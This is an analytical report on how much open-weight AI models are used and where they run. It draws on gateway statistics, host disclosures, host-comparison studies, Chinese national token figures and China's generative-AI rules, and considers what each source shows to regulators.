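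The growth also stopped earlier than on Vercel. Le Monde Informatique cites an analysis by Tunguz in which the open share peaked at about 33% in September, then settled at around 31% while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. Some customers may have chosen open models for their price and been willing to switch back, but the article points out that the timing doesn't prove the price cuts were responsible.

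Many of these organisations were only starting to try more than one model provider. The share of companies that had used only one fell from 64% in July to 28% on 2 November. Databricks counts every provider that a company has used since 20 July, so a single test in August still counts in November. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many companies regularly use several providers.

### Tokens and dollars

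Open models' share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens because their tokens are cheaper. If open models have a share *v* of tokens and a share *s* of spending, the average price of their tokens relative to everyone else's is:

relative price = (*s* ÷ *v*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *v*))

For June on Vercel, this formula gives (0.04 ÷ 0.29) ÷ (0.96 ÷ 0.71), or about 0.10. The last column of Vercel's table uses the same formula. At August's relative price of one eighth, open models would need 89% of tokens to reach half of spending.

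By contrast, Anthropic had 30% of Vercel's tokens in July but 65% of spending, so its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. Because of this price difference, Anthropic still had 64% of spending in August, when open models had 56% of tokens.

Open models vary widely in price. Their share of spending more than doubled in July, and over 90% of that growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Those companies' new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. A customer who moved from DeepSeek to Kimi K3 would have raised the open share of spending without changing the open share of tokens.

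OpenRouter's data have the same pattern. Tunguz, in *model release exhaustion*, estimated that in the week of 10 August the models covering about 80% of the named tokens cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter also publishes each model's share of spending within each type of task. Writing code to carry out a planned change, which OpenRouter calls implementation, accounts for 16.2% of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 only 5.2%, according to Liu (2026) in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. Across all tasks that week, the DeepSeek model had 31% of tokens and Opus 5.5 about 3%.

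Vercel's explanation is that customers pay more for models when a wrong answer would do more harm. In its April data, Anthropic took 87% of spending on back-office work, where a mistake can have legal or financial consequences. Vercel is probably partly right, but a higher price doesn't always buy a better result. Le Monde Informatique reports that in Databricks' tests on its own engineers' coding tasks, the closed models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 89.1%, at average costs of $0.05 and $1.62 per task. The open models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 solved 93.1%.

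The spending figures also differ from what customers paid. Vercel and Databricks calculate spending by multiplying tokens by list prices, partly because some customers use their own accounts with model developers and pay them directly. A large company with a negotiated discount on Claude therefore appears to spend more than it does.

The spending share may matter most to someone deciding which AI company to invest in. It is a worse guide to how much use a government could reach, because an agent running on a five-cent model can read the same files and run the same commands as one running on a model that costs thirty times as much. Token counts come closer to measuring how much work models do, but agents distort them.

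### How agents inflate token counts

In April 2026, 22.2% of the requests on Vercel's gateway ended in a tool call, and those requests accounted for 58.9% of its tokens. Six months earlier the figures were 11.4% and 31.6%. In April, requests that ended in a tool call used about five times as many tokens on average as those that didn't. Vercel says they used about 2.6 times as many as the rest, but that figure compares them with the average for all requests.

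*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found a similar change on OpenRouter. The paper studies how AI use relates to share prices, using licensed OpenRouter records of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, totalled by user, model and day. Requests in which the model called an outside tool grew from almost no tokens in 2024 to roughly half of all tokens by April 2026. Their share of spending rose more slowly because their price per token was falling.

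Counting tool calls is a rough way to identify agents. It overstates their share by including, for example, a chatbot that looks up the weather, which is hardly an agent. It also misses agent steps that make no tool call, as is usually the case for the agent's closing summary after a long repair, and so understates their share. Nobody has published an estimate of which error is larger.

These requests contain so many tokens mainly because an agent's program resends the conversation at every step. Gateways generally count the resent text in full, while hosts discount whatever they have cached, so agents also widen the gap between token counts and spending.

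OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests in the week to 6 December, up from about 1.1 billion a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, weekly tokens rose from 6.18 trillion to 235 trillion. Tokens grew 38-fold while requests grew about sevenfold, because the average request grew from about 5,600 tokens to 28,800. Measuring demand by tokens would therefore overstate the growth in requests by a factor of five, and the number of people using the gateway may have grown even more slowly than requests.

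Agent use can also change how models compare. Kimi K3's requests on Vercel were about twelve times as long as those of its predecessor, K2.5, because customers used K3 for long agent tasks from the start. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's two leading models accounted for 42.2% of tokens in the week to 6 December, while all of DeepSeek's models together received 30.6% of requests. DeepSeek's requests were therefore, on average, at least about 1.7 times as long as those sent to other developers' models.

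The Chinese lead in tokens disappears when usage is measured by requests. Four American developers had 46.9% of that week's requests and four Chinese developers had 43.9%. The two measures differ partly because requests to Chinese models are longer, and partly because the request figures cover all of a developer's models while the national token totals cover only the top ten.

### What routed traffic leaves out

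A gateway records only the requests that customers send through it. According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, private deployments, and consumer apps and websites. Vercel's and Databricks' records have the same gap, so a company that calls Moonshot directly, uses Bedrock under its Amazon contract or runs Qwen on its own premises appears in none of the three.

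These records leave out most of the world's use. Borri and colleagues estimated that OpenRouter handled about 2% of all tokens. They compared its rate in May 2026, about 100 trillion a month, with a worldwide total of 5 to 7 quadrillion, of which Google alone had disclosed 3.2 quadrillion. By late November OpenRouter was processing more than twice as much in a week as it had in all of May, but worldwide use has also grown, and OpenRouter's current share is unknown.

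Open models' share of all AI use is probably well below their share on OpenRouter, for two reasons. Borri and colleagues say that OpenRouter's data probably overrepresent developers and sophisticated users. People who sign up for a gateway want to compare models and switch between them, so they are more likely than most to try a cheap new one. Tunguz adds that the rankings exclude traffic on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own services. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models, citing its size and its customers around the world, but size doesn't make a sample representative.

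Gateway records can't show whether self-hosting is growing or shrinking, because they don't include the tokens that customers process on their own machines. Suppose a gateway carries 100 tokens, 60 of them for open models, and a customer responsible for 20 of those 60 buys a server and runs the same model there. The gateway now carries 80 tokens, 40 of them for open models, so its open share has fallen from 60% to 50% even though people use open models as much as before. The open share could also rise whether self-hosting was growing, shrinking or staying the same.

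The gateways could show which hosts run the open models they route to. OpenRouter logs the host of every request, but its weekly rankings combine each model's tokens across all hosts. The 100 trillion tokens that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed in a week may have run on DeepSeek's own service, on American hosts, or on both.

The other two companies' definitions are more informative on this point. Databricks, an American company, hosted all the open models in its comparison, including the Chinese ones, so it controlled the running copies. Vercel's figures for June and July count only developers serving their own models, so the 36% of its July tokens that went to four Chinese companies' models went to services those companies operate. An American regulator could order Vercel, which is also American, to stop sending them requests, but would have no direct authority over the companies running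 the models.

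## Companies that host open models or rent out the machines

A company that runs open-weight models for others knows more about their use than a gateway does, because it controls the machines and bills the customers. It rarely publishes much of this information, and when it does, it is mostly to attract investors or buyers. Outside China, the main companies are specialist hosts, the big American cloud providers and firms that rent out GPUs.

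### What the hosts disclose

Fireworks AI, a host based in San Mateo, California, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day in July 2026 and earning revenue at a rate of over $1 billion a year, according to its *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*. Fireworks AI (2026) said in its press release that the daily figure had been 15 trillion at its previous funding round, about a year earlier. Its customers include Cursor, Uber and Shopify, and it claims on its website to have more than 10,000 companies as customers.

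Fireworks processed more tokens a day in July than OpenRouter did almost five months later, in early December, when OpenRouter handled about 34 trillion a day. Little of Fireworks' traffic probably passes through gateways, because more than 95% of its tokens come from models that customers have specialised on their own data, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The totals don't show which open-weight models the customers started from or how old those models were.

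The revenue works out to about 7 cents per million tokens, far below the list prices on Fireworks' website. Even the cheap DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is listed at $0.30 per million new input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Much of the traffic is probably cached input, which costs half the normal rate or less according to Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence*. Small customised models and negotiated discounts may account for the rest of the gap.

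It is hard to tell how much Fireworks has grown since July. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in November the company announced more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone, and said this volume had more than doubled since the summer. Lambert therefore expects the total to be well above 100 trillion. But customised models already had at least 38 trillion a day in July, and doubling that would give at least 76 trillion. Either the company understated its volume in November or its two announcements define customised models differently, so the safest figure for customised models is still "more than 40 trillion" a day.

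Other companies disclose less about hosting, even when they publish detailed accounts. The table uses figures from *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which collected them from filings and company announcements.

| Company | Country | Machines | Latest figures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | United States | Rented | Over 40 trillion tokens a day; revenue of $1 billion a year (July 2026) | How revenue divides between inference and training |
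| Groq | United States | Its own | 13 data centres; "trillions" of tokens a week (June 2026) | Revenue |
| Cerebras | United States | Its own | $151.6 million from cloud and other services, out of $510.0 million (2025) | How much of the cloud revenue came from selling tokens |
| Nebius | Netherlands | Its own | $973.8 million from its AI cloud (third quarter of 2026) | The exact revenue of Token Factory, its hosting service |
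| CoreWeave | United States | Its own | $3,661 million (third quarter of 2026) | Any separate figure for inference |

The Cerebras and CoreWeave figures come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where false statements carry legal penalties. The Groq and Fireworks figures come from announcements. Nebius told shareholders that Token Factory, its pay-per-token hosting service, was approaching revenue of several hundred million dollars a year. Nebius's whole AI cloud had third-quarter revenue equivalent to about $3.9 billion a year, so Token Factory is probably a small part of the business.

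CoreWeave got 98% of its revenue from customers who had committed to capacity in advance. Those customers may be training or serving models, and the models may be open or closed. The remaining 2%, about $73 million, came from on-demand services, but Sean warns against treating that as the company's inference business.

Companies that own machines can also rent them to the companies that host models. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), Fireworks rents GPU capacity and resells it as per-token access, dedicated deployments and reserved capacity. A request to Fireworks may therefore involve two companies that a government could approach, Fireworks and the owner of the machine. Fireworks also offers to run its software in a customer's own cloud account.

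Together AI, another American host, sells access by the token, dedicated deployments and rented GPU clusters. What it knows about a customer's model depends on which of these the customer buys. Lambert uses Together, Fireworks and Baseten as indicators of demand for open models, and finds that the token volumes they disclose have grown almost exponentially. But companies choose when to disclose these figures, and probably do so more often after a good month.

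Two security incidents show how much hosts can see. Together AI told customers that some prompts they had sent to its token-billed service in June and July 2026 had leaked, according to its *Security event*. In October, Fireworks disclosed that an intruder had used the company's internal credentials to reach settings in a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs. A host with this kind of access could also identify customers for a regulator and, depending on what data it keeps, report how they use a model.

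### The gap at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The large clouds may run more open-weight models than the specialists. Many companies already have contracts with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so they can add a model from the catalogue without finding a new supplier. Lambert thinks Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure probably have a major share of open-model inference, but has not seen either company break down its usage by type of model.

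Google publishes token totals with its earnings, both for the whole company and for developers' use of its models. These totals mostly measure Google's own closed models, so they don't help much here. Catalogue listings don't help much either, because a cloud can offer dozens of open models that few customers use.

This leaves a large gap in any estimate of where open models run. If the three clouds serve as many open-model tokens as Fireworks does, estimates based on the specialist hosts are far too low. The gap matters less for regulation, since all three are American companies that know who their customers are and could count open-model use if a government required it.

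### Who sells GLM 5.3

GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a good test of how easily one host can replace another. It supports tool calls and did well in Databricks' coding tests. Z.ai released it on 18 August 2026, and by 4 October the comparison site ModelIndex listed 42 providers for it (*GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

The table lists seven of these companies, with prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows what the hypothetical bug fix from earlier sections would cost, with 65,000 new input tokens, about a million cached ones and 15,500 output tokens.

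| Host | Country | New input | Cached input | Output | Bits per parameter | Tokens per second | Cost of the bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | United States | $0.05 | $0.04 | $4.40 | Not stated | 199 | $0.11 |
| DeepInfra | United States | $0.56 | $0.13 | $2.50 | 4 | 147 | $0.20 |
| Reka | United States | $0.17 | $0.17 | $3.00 | Not stated | 8 | $0.23 |
| DigitalOcean | United States | $0.91 | $0.17 | $2.86 | Not stated | 64 | $0.28 |
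| Baseten | United States | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 | 4 | 86 | $0.30 |
| Alibaba | China | $1.19 | $0.24 | $3.74 | Not stated | 80 | $0.38 |
| Z.ai | China | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | 8 | 78 | $0.42 |

Prices for new input differ 28-fold, but the cost of the repair differs less than fourfold because most of its input is cached. Baseten and Z.ai charge the same prices for new input and for output, but the repair costs 29% less at Baseten because Baseten charges less for cached input.

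Speed can matter more than these differences of a few cents. Writing the repair's 15,500 output tokens would take about 78 seconds at InferenceNet's measured speed and 32 minutes at Reka's. Reka also limits conversations to 262,000 tokens, which is enough for this repair but not for some longer ones. Most of the other hosts accept about a million. The site's speed measurements may not all be reliable, however. It lists AtlasCloud at 2,174 tokens a second after a five-second wait, probably because the host held back its answer and sent it all at once.

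New versions reach several hosts almost immediately. Z.ai released GLM 5.4 on 2 December, and seven providers, including Z.ai, offered it the next day, according to *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Five of the six outside hosts matched Z.ai's price of $1.40 for new input. Less than seven weeks after GLM 5.3 was released, 19 sellers were offering it for less than that. In the first measurements of GLM 5.4, Z.ai's own service was up 88% of the time, while every other host for which ModelIndex had a figure was up at least 99% of the time.

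Some hosts are based outside both China and the United States. In late October, the French developer Mistral AI and the Dutch company Nebius were selling access to the previous version, GLM 5.2, according to *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Alibaba had a separate offer labelled "us-east-1", which suggests that a Chinese company was running a Chinese model on machines in the eastern United States. A model's developer, its host and the host's machines can each be in a different country.

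The number of sellers overstates the number of independent operators. ModelIndex includes a marketplace, CheaperInference, and lists some companies more than once. It counted 36 providers for GLM 5.2, while Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 16. Some hosts may also rent GPUs from the same cloud, so a single failure or government order could affect several of them.

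A list of sellers doesn't show how much each one sells. GLM 5.3 could have 42 providers while two or three of them serve most of its traffic. Customers have alternatives to any one host, but use may still be concentrated enough for a regulator to reach most of it through a few companies.

### How much the "same" model differs between hosts

Two studies in 2026 measured what customers get when several hosts sell a model under one name. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, including DeepSeek V3.1, Gemma 3 and three versions of Llama. They sent requests through a public gateway and fixed each request to one host. They measured at the start, after 13 days and after 43 days.

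The short tests covered 18 combinations of model and task. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8, and response times by a factor of up to 68. The hosts of each model did equally well on an easy task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, but not on multi-step arithmetic, where the 11 hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75%. Chance explains some of a gap like this in a short test, but in larger tests of 100 or 150 questions, one host's Llama 3.3 70B was also nearly normal on knowledge questions and far worse at multi-step reasoning.

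Customers can't avoid this by paying more. He and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and are near zero when two things are unrelated. The median correlation was +0.05 between price and accuracy and zero between price and availability. It was −0.61 between price and response time, so more expensive hosts were generally faster. The cheapest host fell more than five points below the best one in 5 of the 18 combinations, compared with about 3 for the most expensive host.

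The stated number of bits per parameter is not a reliable guide to quality. He and colleagues found that hosts with the same quantization label differed sharply in accuracy. Quantization is therefore only one possible cause of differences in accuracy. Other possible causes are the serving software and settings such as limits on answer length.

A good choice of host can also go out of date. In one study, He and colleagues looked for the cheapest host that was within five points of the best and available more than 90% of the time. The answer changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases in the first 13 days and in 2 of 18 in the next 30 days. Posted prices hardly moved. The answer changed mostly because hosts recovered from outages, limited requests or left the market, and occasionally because quality dropped.

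*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real traffic from October to December 2025. The records come from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to 29 hosts. About 89% of requests came from inside China, so the study is weaker evidence about hosts elsewhere. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping's owner, which benefits if customers believe that routing is worthwhile.

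In this sample, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models and differed mainly in service. Some responded slowly in fewer than 0.3% of calls, others in nearly 5%. Li and colleagues don't publish their threshold for "slow", so these rates are hard to compare with other measurements. Across about a million requests for DeepSeek V3.2, choosing among hosts produced text about 90% faster on average than using DeepSeek's own service.

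Some hosts cut the maximum length of a conversation, which can rule them out for an agent working through a large codebase, however cheap or fast they are. Hosts also reported errors inconsistently, sometimes marking a failed request as successful and returning an empty answer. A person would notice and try again, but an agent's program might treat the empty answer as the end of the task.

A customer's agent software can also limit the choice of host. Li and colleagues tested whether 18 hosts accepted requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. On average, 12.2 hosts supported OpenAI's format for a given model, but only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. A customer whose software was written for Anthropic's format therefore had far fewer alternative hosts than a list of providers would suggest.

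The studies disagree about prices, perhaps because they cover different models. Chinese developers sell most of the models in AI Ping's data themselves, which gives other hosts a price to match. Llama had the widest price differences in He and colleagues' tests, and Meta's own service has never set the market price in the same way. Prices also seem to diverge over time, since hosts matched Z.ai's price for GLM 5.4 on the first day, but their prices for the older GLM 5.3 varied widely.

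Neither study measured whether agents complete long tasks. Small differences between hosts could add up over many calls. If a faulty host spoiled one call in a hundred and the agent never recovered, 27% of repairs that take 31 calls would fail. Agents often notice and correct mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller.

Artificial Analysis has begun independent checks that are closer to agents' work. It compares hosts of GLM 5.2 with a reference version on a mixture of tool calls, difficult exam questions and long documents. Fireworks says it compares each model it hosts with the developer's original by measuring how far their next-token predictions diverge. It reports a divergence below 0.007, where zero means identical predictions. This is a strict test of whether a host has altered a model, but the result is Fireworks' own.

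### Renting the machine instead

A customer who wants to control the model's version and settings can rent GPUs and install it themselves. Runpod, based in New Jersey, rents GPUs to more than 500,000 developers and companies. It published an analysis of its platform in March 2026. According to Daniels, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the language model Runpod's customers installed most often.

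Runpod based this on what its machines were running, so it doesn't depend on survey respondents knowing which model they use. But its public summaries give only Qwen's rank, without its share or the number of deployments. Counting deployments also doesn't measure how many tokens a model processes, so a Qwen model that answers ten requests a day could count as much as one that answers a million. Many of the 500,000 customers generate images or video, so they are not a sample of language-model users.

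Qwen leads on Runpod, while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand (2026) found a similar split in *The ATOM Report*, with Qwen ahead in downloads and DeepSeek ahead in tokens on OpenRouter. They attribute the split to model size, because Qwen comes in many sizes, including very small ones, while DeepSeek's most used models are large. A small Qwen model fits on one rented GPU, but a large DeepSeek model needs a whole server, which makes buying it by the token more attractive. The mix of models on a gateway is therefore a poor guide to what people install for themselves.

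Customers can rent enough GPUs to run large models too. Runpod lets them order clusters of up to 64 H100s that are ready within minutes, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. That is twice the minimum number Kimi K3 needs, and a company that would never buy the machines could afford to rent them for a day.

A Runpod customer usually packages a model with the software to run it and uploads the package. Runpod starts it on a GPU and gives the customer an address for requests. It can add hundreds of copies when demand rises and shut them all down when requests stop. The deployment is self-hosted because the customer chooses the model, the version and any safety filters.

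A deployment on Runpod depends on the company, which bills the account, can end the rental and estimates where users are from their internet addresses. Customers might prevent Runpod from classifying their models by renaming or encrypting the files, but most have no reason to. Runpod learns more about what customers run when they use its ready-made options, which include templates for common serving software and popular models loaded in advance so that they start faster.

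Runpod has customers in 183 countries. The company says India is its second-largest market, after the United States, and Europe accounts for nearly a third of its traffic. An American rule requiring rental companies to identify their customers would therefore cover many users abroad who consider their models self-hosted, though a customer could avoid it by moving the same package to a rental company in another country.

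## Chinese clouds and the developers' own services

In China, cloud companies and model developers sell most access to hosted models, and independent hosts like Fireworks sell much less. The most widely quoted usage figures come from officials and state media. These figures combine open-weight models with closed ones such as ByteDance's Doubao, and it is often unclear what is being counted.

### How many tokens China processes

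The National Data Administration, which is in charge of China's data policy, estimates how many tokens models process in the country each day. Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026) gives the agency's figures from 2024 onwards. The latest total attributed to the agency is 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, which *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) credits to the agency's head, Liu Liehong.

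| Period | Tokens a day | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | Over 175 trillion | CCID, a research institute of the industry ministry |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | State broadcaster CCTV, naming no agency |
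| First half of 2026 | 16 trillion on average | IDC, a market research company; hosted models only |

The two figures for June, 500 trillion and 175 trillion, are far apart. The higher one comes from a CCTV report carried in 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, and the lower one from IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), an article about a plan by the industry ministry, repeated the 500 trillion figure in September. The ministry's own institute published the 175 trillion figure seven weeks later. In mid-November CCTV was still presenting 500 trillion as the latest figure, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). The older figure of 140 trillion, for March, was cited at the launch of a report at that month's World Internet Conference, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026).

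If CCTV's figure is right, use grew 3.6-fold between March and June, after growing 40% in the previous three months. Growth that fast is possible, since Alibaba told investors that demand for tokens through its API, the interface that customers' software calls, was more than ten times as high in May and June as in the previous November and December. But 500 trillion a day is about 15 quadrillion a month, at least twice what Borri and colleagues estimated for the whole world in May. Even March's 140 trillion a day is hard to reconcile with their estimate, because it comes to 4.3 quadrillion a month and Google alone disclosed another 3.2 quadrillion. Either their world total leaves out much of China's use or the Chinese figures include more kinds of processing.

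Dividing the daily total by the number of users raises similar doubts. IT之家 cites an official report that more than 700 million people in China used generative AI by mid-2026. At 500 trillion tokens a day, each person would average about 700,000 tokens daily, roughly two-thirds of what the hypothetical 31-call bug fix uses. Few people use that many by chatting, so agents and companies' automated systems would have to account for most of the total. The March figure is the safest of the three, and CCID's is easier to reconcile with it than CCTV's.

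The definitions may get better, because Liu said on 20 November that his agency would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens (每经网, *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景*, 2026).

### OpenRouter and the national total

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 30 trillion a day. That is 21% of the national total for March, 17% of CCID's figure for June and 6% of CCTV's. Using the following week's total would raise all three percentages by a fifth.

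None of these figures is a share of Chinese use. OpenRouter's total comes from customers around the world and includes requests to American models. The national total presumably comes mostly from apps, internal systems and API calls inside China that don't go through OpenRouter. The two totals overlap only partly, for instance when a customer abroad uses OpenRouter to reach a model running in China.

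The difference in dates distorts the ratio even more. OpenRouter handled 3.2 trillion tokens a day in May, about 2% of CCID's June total and 0.6% of CCTV's. Most of the apparent 17% or 6% therefore comes from comparing OpenRouter's November traffic with China's traffic five months earlier.

Cached text could also make a large difference, because OpenRouter counts it in full and the Chinese totals were published without a rule for counting it. The bug fix uses about 1.1 million tokens if cached text is counted and about 80,000 if only new input and output are, a 14-fold difference. Models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, especially Chinese text.

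IDC's count is more comparable to OpenRouter's because both cover access that companies sell to customers. 电子产品世界's *中国MaaS市场实现近9倍增长* (2026), written by an IDC analyst, puts the Chinese market for hosted models at 2,858 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026. The daily average of 16 trillion was about five times OpenRouter's rate in May, but only about a ninth of the official national total for March. Most of the tokens in the national total therefore probably come from companies running models for their own apps and internal systems.

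### Which companies sell the models

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, and Alibaba Cloud both announced on 29 October that IDC had ranked them first. 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实* explains that both were right, because Volcano Engine led in revenue from hosted models of every kind and Alibaba led in language models. The language-model shares in the table come from 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026), and the approximate figures follow from 钛媒体's estimates. Z.ai is the international name of the developer Zhipu.

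| Company | Main models | Language-model revenue, first half of 2026 | All hosted-model revenue, first half of 2026 | Tokens, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen, some open and some closed | 46.6% | About 25% | 28% |
| Z.ai | GLM, mostly open | 10.6% | About 5% | Not stated |
| Volcano Engine | Doubao, closed | 10.2% | 45.1% | 49.5% |

Video accounts for most of the difference between the two rankings. Video models brought in 32.7% of the market's revenue, but 钛媒体 estimates that they used only 3% to 4% of its tokens. About 89% of Volcano Engine's revenue came from video and other models that don't produce text, so the 45.1% figure isn't useful for judging agent use.

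IDC's figures put only loose limits on open models' share of the market, because they don't separate open and closed models. If all of Z.ai's revenue came from open-weight models and all of Volcano Engine's language-model revenue came from Doubao, open models had between 11% and 90% of language-model revenue. The range is so wide mainly because of Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many Qwen models but keeps some of the strongest closed. Its managers said that the great majority of revenue on its model platform came from its own models. Volcano Engine also hosts other developers' models, including DeepSeek's, so even the upper limit is approximate.

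Closed models probably account for a large share of the national total. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, about half of the official total for the end of that year. Much of this presumably came from ByteDance's own apps, so IDC would not count it as sales of hosted models. If Doubao has kept its share, open-weight models can't have much more than half of China's tokens, whatever their share on OpenRouter.

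Public figures for the other two big clouds, Baidu and Tencent, are harder to use. 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026) ranks Baidu fourth in language-model revenue, just ahead of the speech-technology company iFlytek, but doesn't give either company's share. Tencent was not in the top six. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports Tencent's claim that its Hunyuan 3 model processed 68 times as many tokens in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had. Without a figure for Hunyuan 2, that ratio doesn't show how large the service is.

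DeepSeek was not in the top six either, although its models lead on OpenRouter. Its low prices probably explain part of its absence, and customers in China can also buy its models from the big clouds, which then receive the revenue. Revenue rankings are therefore especially likely to understate the use of cheap open models.

PPIO, in sixth place, was the only independent host in the top six. 金融界 reported that PPIO was processing more than 3.4 trillion tokens a day by the end of September. The article is an AI-written summary of other companies' data, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Fireworks had already reported more than 40 trillion in July. But Liu described a rapid rise of "token factories", businesses that used to rent out computing power and now run models on it and sell the output. With such a business, a government would find the same company responsible for both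 the machine and the model.

China's three state-controlled telephone companies also sell tokens. Xinhua describes a Beijing resident who pays China Mobile about 60 yuan a month for a cloud phone with an AI agent and 50 million tokens. Those tokens would cover about 45 of the hypothetical bug fixes. Telephone accounts in China are tied to customers' legal identities, so the government can trace this use more easily than almost any other.

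### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

The four developers best known for open-weight agent models all sell access to their models directly, in China and abroad. DeepSeek offers one service worldwide and stated in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored users' personal data in China. This is one reason some foreign governments have restricted the service. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax each run one platform for customers in China and another for customers elsewhere. The Chinese platforms generally ask for a local phone number or proof of identity, while the international ones accept an email address and a foreign bank card.

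A separate international platform doesn't show where the models run, because a developer can sign contracts through a foreign subsidiary, rent machines in a third country and manage them from Beijing. A regulator would need to know all three locations, which aren't in a price list.

The developers' figures on volume are incomplete. DeepSeek processed 776 billion tokens in 24 hours in February 2025, but that count covers its free app and website as well as paying developers, in China and abroad. The figure is also too old to indicate DeepSeek's current size, since the national total grew about a hundredfold during 2025 from the "just over 1 trillion" that Cheng and Hu give for the start of the year.

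IDC's market data allow a rough estimate of how many tokens Z.ai processed. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai had 10.6% of language-model revenue, or about 530 million yuan. If its share of tokens had been the same, it would have processed about 1.7 trillion a day. The true figure was probably lower, because GLM models cost more than many of their Chinese competitors.

Evidence about foreign customers comes mostly from the gateways they use. The four developers' own services received 36% of Vercel's tokens in July, but none of the open-model tokens in Databricks' index. Application builders seeking the lowest price may be willing to send data to a Chinese developer, while large companies more often want an American host. The two gateways serve such different customers that averaging their figures would mean little.

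OpenRouter's rankings set an upper limit on how many tokens it sent to the developers' own services. In late November, that limit was about 11.5 trillion tokens a day for DeepSeek's two leading models and 1.7 trillion for GLM 5.3 Flash. It excludes usage by customers who sign up with a developer directly, and the number of those customers is unknown.

Chinese companies have good reason to seek more of this business. IDC's analyst writes that prices and profit margins are generally higher abroad, and that foreign sales are becoming a new source of revenue for the leading sellers. Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) reports that Saudi government agencies made detailed inquiries at MiniMax's stand at a Shanghai conference in July. These inquiries show interest, but they don't show how many tokens Saudi Arabia buys or whether it would want the model on its own machines.

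### What Chinese rules cover

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Whoever provides the service is responsible for its output. This includes a company that downloads Qwen and builds a public chatbot on it, even though Alibaba trained the model.

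A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, report them, and keep records. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Products that only call a model that has already completed this process can use a simpler registration.

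The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A hospital that installed GLM on its own server would be exempt if it used the model only in an agent that helps staff search medical records. If it also put the model on its website to answer patients' questions, it would become a provider under the Measures. Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information apply in both cases. They protect the records but don't require the hospital to have its model assessed or to tell anyone which version it runs.

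A platform that serves only customers abroad also seems to fall outside the Measures. The developer is still a Chinese company that the government can give orders to, but the rules don't require it to monitor users abroad as it must monitor users in China.

### Models on the customer's own machines

According to IDC, Chinese organisations spent 2.88 billion yuan on private deployment of large models in the first half of 2026, 108% more than a year earlier. Government, manufacturing, energy and finance accounted for most of the demand. These customers wanted to keep data secure, adapt the models to their work, and use Chinese hardware and software that foreign suppliers could not cut off.

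Hosted models brought in 10.63 billion yuan over the same six months, up 889% from a year earlier. Based on the two growth rates, private deployment brought in about 1.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 and hosted models about 1.1 billion. Private deployment's share of the combined market therefore fell from more than half to about a fifth in a year. Its share is still over a third if video and other hosted models that don't produce text are excluded.

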